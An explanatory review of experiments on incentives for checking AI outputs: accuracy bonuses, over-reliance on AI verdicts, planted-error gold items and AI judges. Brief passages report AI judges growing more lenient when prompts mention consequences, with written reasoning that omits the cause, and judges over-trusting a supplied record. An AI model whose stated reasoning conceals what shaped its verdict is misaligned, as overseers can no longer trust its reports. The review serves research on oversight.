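Paying for accuracy could make careful checking worth the effort, but it could also encourage workers to copy the AI system's answers. If the system is right 88% of the time and a worker is right 75% of the time, she earns more by accepting all its answers than by trusting her own judgement. If she does that, the human check her employer paid for doesn't take place. A bonus is more likely to help if the worker can tell, at least roughly, when the system is wrong.

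### A bonus for checking AI-written sentences

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), nearly all from Google DeepMind, tested a bonus on a realistic task. Online workers researched 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024, and decided whether each sentence was accurate. The researchers scored the workers' judgements against the majority verdict of three raters with special training in fact-checking.

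They also built an AI fact-checker, which searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how much the runs agreed. Across all sentences, it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for the average worker. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time and people did better. The results for the bonus come from these 280 sentences.

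Workers who judged at least six sentences and got at least 80% of them right could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

| Workers | No bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help, all 280 sentences | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| No AI help, sentences the AI fact-checker got wrong | 61.4% | 67.1% |
| Shown the AI's search results and evidence, all 280 sentences | 73.3% | 72.4% |

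Neither change across all 280 sentences was statistically significant. For workers without AI help, the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 8. A chart caption in the paper gives their accuracy without the bonus as 69.3% instead of 67.3%, which would eliminate the gain.

The improvement on sentences that the fact-checker got wrong was barely significant (p = 0.049), and it was one of several comparisons. The overall averages imply that accuracy on the other sentences fell by about a point. These workers also never saw the fact-checker's verdicts, so their improvement is not evidence about over-reliance. The sentences that the fact-checker got wrong were harder for people too.

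Other workers saw the fact-checker's evidence, reasoning and verdict. When the verdict was wrong, their odds of answering correctly were 54% lower than those of workers without help. Among workers who could earn the bonus, the odds were 67% lower. The gap seems to have grown because the bonus improved the answers of people working alone but not those of people who had seen the wrong verdict.

The bonus made people work more slowly, by about the same amount with and without help. The extra time did not produce many more correct answers, as with the students in Nairobi who could earn a month's income. The workers who saw the fact-checker's verdicts did not see its confidence, so they could not easily tell that they were judging the sentences on which it was least reliable.

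The bonus rule may also have weakened the incentive. Workers in the main experiments judged about 36 sentences on average. A worker who is right 67% of the time has a 36% chance of getting at least five of six sentences right, but only about a 6% chance of getting at least 29 of 36 right. A typical worker was therefore unlikely to reach 80%, and would have had a better chance if she had stopped after six.

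The results may not apply to all machine outputs. On sentences where the fact-checker was more confident, accepting its verdict would usually have been right. The study's sentences also came from chatbots that are now several generations old, and newer models may make fewer mistakes or mistakes that are harder to find. The workers with both AI help and a bonus took part a week later than those with AI help alone, so other differences between the weeks could have affected the comparison. The unassisted groups worked at the same time, so the comparison between them is more reliable.

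### Evidence, practice and voting

The same study found several larger improvements that did not depend on a bonus.

| Change | Sentences | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy bonus | 280 low-confidence | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| AI's search results and evidence, without its verdict | 280 low-confidence | 67.3% | 73.3% |
| More practice | 280 low-confidence | 67.3% | 74.1% |
| Majority vote among workers shown evidence | 280 low-confidence | 75.1% | 84.5% |
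| Majority vote among workers without help | All 1,918 | 75.1% | 80.6% or 84.7% |

Showing workers evidence without a verdict raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and did not lower it when the AI was wrong. Showing the reasoning and verdict as well raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but losses when it was wrong cancelled out most of this gain. An employer can therefore reduce over-reliance by changing what workers see, even if paying them more does not.

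The gain from practice is less certain because the researchers did not assign practice at random. They tested a later wave of workers from the same pool, many of whom had done similar tasks in the meantime, and some of the weaker workers may have dropped out. Evidence from the AI no longer helped this later group, and seeing the AI's full output with a confidence score lowered their accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

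The paper gives two figures for majority voting without help in the first wave of workers, 80.6% in the main text and 84.7% in an appendix, and doesn't explain the difference. Voting therefore added either 5.5 or 9.6 percentage points. Either gain is well above the 1.6 points from the bonus, although the voting gains cover all the sentences instead of just the difficult ones. Voting also costs more, since it took about five workers per sentence, whereas the bonus could at most double each worker's pay.

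Jain and colleagues also combined people and machines by accepting the AI's verdict when it was confident and using the workers' majority verdict on the other 280 sentences. The AI alone was 87.7% accurate over the whole set. The combination was 89.3% accurate, or 91.3% when the workers saw the AI's evidence. The improvement came from choosing who judged each sentence rather than from making any individual try harder.

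### Higher pay for solving mazes

An earlier experiment found that money did reduce over-reliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked 114 people to find the exits of difficult mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Each person earned 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other, in random order. People accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers at the higher rate.

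Making the AI's mistakes easier to see reduced over-reliance more than higher pay did. Half of the participants saw only the exit the AI chose, while the other half also saw its proposed route drawn on the maze. On the researchers' statistical scale, the higher pay reduced over-reliance by 0.93 and the drawn route reduced it by 2.47. In a smaller test, the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it went through a wall. None of the 15 participants who saw this accepted a wrong answer.

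These results fit the theory that people weigh the effort of checking against the reward. A bonus is also especially likely to help with mazes, because anyone who follows the route carefully can find out whether it works, but someone carefully checking a sentence about vitamin levels in berries may find two respectable websites that disagree.

### A bonus that did not depend on accuracy

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) also tested an incentive in *Confirmation bias*, though a very indirect one. In the first of their two studies, 192 people answered four questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants guessed first, discussed the question with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and then gave a final answer.

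The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right for 75% of them. Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model, which is less than if they had copied its answer to every question.

Half of the participants knew they might earn a £6 bonus. To qualify, they had to question the model in a way that GPT-3.5 could imitate to answer 72 similar questions at least 10 percentage points more accurately. Knowing about the bonus had no significant effect on people's accuracy, their calibration or how far they moved towards the model's answer.

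Nobody earned the bonus, and a participant could have answered all four questions correctly without receiving it, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of paying people for correct answers. Everyone also received £18.16 for taking part, three times the value of the bonus. Most participants knew very little about the subjects, and whatever the bonus, they could not have learned Lojban grammar in the seven minutes or so they spent on each question.

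### Extra pay for answering without the AI

Employers could also pay people extra to reach an answer themselves. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, begin with a version of the effort condition. A person who cares only about their expected gain accepts an AI's answer when

AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − (cost of effort / money at stake)

The money at stake is the reward for a correct answer plus any penalty for a wrong one. Suppose a worker would be right 80% of the time on her own, the AI is right 70% of the time, and she values the effort of working out an answer at 2 pence. If a correct answer earns 6 pence, doing the work raises her expected earnings by only 0.6 pence, so she accepts the AI's answer. If it earns 30 pence, doing the work raises them by 3 pence, so she works out the answer herself.

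Holstein and colleagues tested this idea with 180 people, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images. They could accept the AI's answer or choose from 16 categories themselves. One group earned 6p per correct answer. A second earned 3p per correct answer and another 3p if they had chosen the category themselves. The third earned 3p per correct answer and another 6p for choosing the category themselves, but only on images where the AI's confidence was low.

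| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when AI is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose a category but gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Average accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Average number of images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced the number of answers that people accepted directly, but many people who chose a category themselves picked the same one as the AI. Some of them must have honestly agreed with it, but others wrote that they had clicked through to collect the bonus. An employer who measured only how often workers accepted the AI's answer would have overestimated how much independent checking the bonuses produced.

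The researchers report that the targeted bonus significantly improved accuracy and that the universal bonus significantly reduced it. Both differences are only about 0.1 standard deviations, which would not normally come close to significance with 60 people in each group. Their weighted test seems to have treated the data as coming from a much larger sample. Participants with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images completed gives about 15 correct answers per person with the targeted bonus and 16 without a bonus.

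The targeted bonus looked most useful on images that people usually identified better than the AI, where accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3%. An employer would want this result, but with a sample of this size, the true effect could easily be zero.

### Why the results differ

*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers, published up to late 2023, about people who made decisions with AI help. Fifty-two of the papers mentioned bonuses, but only 12 discussed how incentives might have affected their results, and very few deliberately varied the incentives. Researchers rarely explained how they chose the amounts.

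The few papers that varied pay reached different conclusions. One found that rewards affected over-reliance, while another found that the amount at stake did not change how much people trusted a model. Kaur and colleagues point out that these studies used different tasks and conditions and measured different outcomes. The experiments described here differ in the same ways:

| Study | Task | What earned the reward | Effect of the reward |
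|---|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Mazes | Each correct answer | Less over-reliance |
| Jain and colleagues | Sentences the AI was unsure about | At least 80% correct | Slower work, no clear effect on overall accuracy or over-reliance |
| Recchia and colleagues | Law, medicine and Lojban | A useful example for a model to imitate | No significant effect |
| Holstein and colleagues | Distorted images | Correct answers chosen without accepting the AI's | Fewer answers accepted directly, little change in accuracy |

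The mazes were difficult too, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern. People could check a proposed route much more reliably than a disputed fact. Checking was also tied more directly to pay in the mazes, where someone could earn 50 cents by spending an extra minute. An extra minute on a sentence only slightly improved a worker's chance of reaching the 80% threshold.

The studies also measured over-reliance differently. Vasconcelos and colleagues counted how often people agreed with a wrong answer, while Jain and colleagues compared workers who saw the AI's output with workers who did not. A bonus that makes everyone more careful would lower the first measure but might not lower the second. This difference probably doesn't explain why the studies disagree, because workers who saw wrong verdicts in the fact-checking study seem to have been no more accurate with the bonus than without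 it.

We have only one result in favour of higher pay, and it comes from a task in which checking was certain to work. For claims that take skill or outside knowledge to check, the experiments do not show that a bonus reduces over-reliance, but they are too small or too indirect to rule it out.

### Workers who hand the task to a model

Bonuses can also attract workers who don't do the checking themselves. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 large language models on eight tasks that economists use to measure people's effort, such as adding numbers, counting zeros in a table and solving small Sudoku puzzles. At 25 cents per correct answer, every model would have earned more than it cost to run. The most expensive model cost less than 40 cents for 20 attempts at a task.

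A worker who earns a bonus for judging an AI's output correctly therefore has a reason to paste the output into another AI. This may raise her accuracy, since Jain's fact-checker was better than the average worker. But an employer who wants an independent human opinion won't get one, and the two models may make the same mistake. Majority voting would also help less if several workers consulted the same model.

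### Offering rewards to AI models

Developers already use models to judge the outputs of other models. A reward can change a model's behaviour during training because the developer uses it to adjust the model. The experiments in this area instead put a promise or warning in the prompt, so they test how the model responds to the words.

Belotti and colleagues told the models in one condition that they would earn 50 cents for each correct answer and in another that they would earn nothing. Average accuracy was 68.6% with the offer, 68.1% when told they would earn nothing, and 68.5% with a neutral prompt that did not mention money. Each average covers thousands of attempts, so a large benefit is unlikely. However, the models were solving problems, not judging other models' answers.

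The researchers argue that a language model always makes its maximum effort, because each question sets off a fixed process. This claim is too strong for models that write out intermediate reasoning, since they can reason for longer on one question than on another. The experiment limited the combined length of the reasoning and answer, which may have left the models little room to respond to the promise. The results show that the promise didn't help under those conditions, but they don't explain why it didn't.

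Other kinds of wording do affect models. In *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), a prompt that encouraged caution made GPT-OSS-20B, a small model, hedge more and make fewer confident mistakes. It also modestly improved accuracy when the model reasoned at length. A prompt that stressed competence made the model's answers shorter but riskier. The researchers interpret these results mainly as a change in style, which an employer who judges a model by how careful it sounds could mistake for better checking.

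Telling a model that its verdict has consequences can also make the verdict less reliable. *Context Over Content* (2026) tested AI judges on the same 1,520 responses while varying a sentence in the prompt about the consequences of their verdicts. The judges became more lenient when the prompt mentioned consequences, even if it presented them as a reward. Their written reasoning did not mention the added sentence, so a reader could not have learned from it why the verdict had changed. The experiment did not test pay for accuracy, since the consequences did not depend on whether the judge was right. But it suggests that raising the stakes in a prompt won't necessarily make an AI judge stricter.

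### Models that bet on other models' answers

A small pilot, Todasco's (2025) *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, came closer to testing a reward for accurate judgement. Six models answered 100 maths and logic questions, and three other models then predicted whether each answer would be correct. The predicting models saw the questions and short descriptions of the six models, but not the answers, so they could not check them for errors.

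In one condition, the predictors said whether each answer would be right. In the other, they started with a million units of a fictional currency and bet between 1 and 100,000 units on each prediction. They doubled their stake if they were right and lost it if they were wrong. All the predictors learned the correct results after each of the four rounds.

Across nine runs each, average accuracy was 79.1% without betting and 81.5% with it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). Between the first and last rounds, the predictors improved by 12 percentage points with betting and 3 points without it. Almost half of that difference arose because the betting runs started out less accurate.

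A simple strategy would have beaten both averages. Four of the six models answered at least 90% of the questions correctly, while the other two got 22% and 38%. Someone who always predicted success for the four strong models and failure for the two weak ones would have been right 86% of the time. The predictors did not know these figures at the start, but they could have learned the pattern from the results of each round. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether betting helps a model judge individual answers.

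Bet size was more informative. Predictions were correct 74% of the time when the bet was up to 1,000 units, and in 168 of 170 cases when it was at least 40,000. An employer could use bet size to decide which outputs to send to a human checker.

But the predictors in the other condition could answer only yes or no. Todasco did not compare bets with a plain request for a probability, which might have revealed the same information. Bets at even odds also aren't a proper scoring rule. A predictor maximizes its average winnings by betting the maximum on its surest predictions until it runs out of money, just as a linear scoring rule encourages people to exaggerate. The bets can therefore show which predictions a model is more sure about, but we can't read them directly as probabilities.

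### Planting errors so that checking pays

One way to avoid the verifier's dilemma is to mix in gold items, which are tasks with known answers, without announcing them. If some gold items contain errors, validators have more errors to find, so a smaller reward is enough to make checking worthwhile.

Suppose that 20% of the items a validator receives are gold items containing errors, and that each check costs her $1 in time and effort. She doesn't know which items the employer has planted. If she finds every planted error she checks, a reward of $5 for each one gives her an average of 0.2 × $5 = $1 per item, which exactly repays the cost. The general condition is

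share of planted errors × chance of spotting one × reward ≥ cost of a check

A validator who notices only 80% of the planted errors needs a reward of $6.25. The unpaid *BMJ* reviewers in the planted-error study found about 29% of the errors in that study, and at that rate the reward would have to be about $17.

In a batch of 100 items, the employer pays a total of $100 for 20 planted errors, or $1.25 for each of the 80 real items. This amount doesn't depend on how many real items are wrong. If 1% of them are, the rewards come to about $125 for each real error found. That is similar to the cost of offering $100 for each real error, but the employer can calculate what it owes without knowing whether any of the real items are wrong.

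It could plant fewer errors and pay more for each one found. If it plants errors in 5% of items and pays $20 for each, only five in every 100 checks go to fake problems. But the validator's earnings become less predictable. In a batch of 20 items, she has about a 36% chance of finding no planted errors, compared with 1% when a fifth of the items contain them.

These calculations assume the only way to find planted errors is to check everything properly. But if the employer creates errors by changing dates, for example, validators may learn to check dates and ignore the rest. Suppose a glance costs a validator 10 cents per item and reveals every planted error, while a careful check costs $1. Over 100 items, a validator who glances spends $10 to earn $100, and a careful colleague spends $100 to earn the same amount. The validator who glances makes $90 more but finds none of the real errors.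 Raising the reward wouldn't help, because both would receive the increase.

Planted errors that are too obvious also make validators look more accurate than they are. The employer might do better to use mistakes that the same AI system has made and experts have confirmed. It would have to replace them regularly, because validators may share the answers and newer models may make different mistakes. Errors from 2023 chatbots could train people to look for problems that have become rare.

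As with rewards for real errors, the employer has to fine false alarms, or a validator could collect the full $100 by flagging everything. It therefore needs some gold items that it knows are correct. Suppose each batch contains 20 planted errors, 20 items known to be correct and 60 real items. The validator earns $6 for each planted error she flags and is fined $6 for each correct gold item she flags. The table compares what a validator would gain from 100 items after subtracting the cost of her effort.

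| Validator's strategy | $5 reward, no fine | $6 reward, $6 fine |
|---|---|---|
| Check every item properly | $0 | $20 |
| Flag every item without checking | $100 | $0 |
| Flag nothing | $0 | $0 |
| Glance for signs of planted errors | $90 | $110 |

The fine makes careful checking better than flagging everything, but it doesn't stop validators from looking for signs of planted errors, and it leaves little room for honest mistakes. Someone who checks every item but misses 10% of the planted errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct gold items would gain only $2. The scheme also costs more, at up to $2 per real item, because only 60 of the 100 items are real.

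Tests of model validators also need to count false alarms. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) found that when AI judges saw a record about the documents they were checking, they missed some problems they had caught from the documents alone. Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught most or all of these problems again when they were warned that the record was incomplete or when it was given less authority. But their false alarms on decoys also rose back to about the level seen with the documents alone. They seem to have stopped relying on the record instead of weighing it against the text case by case. Counting only the problems caught would have made the warning look like a clear improvement.
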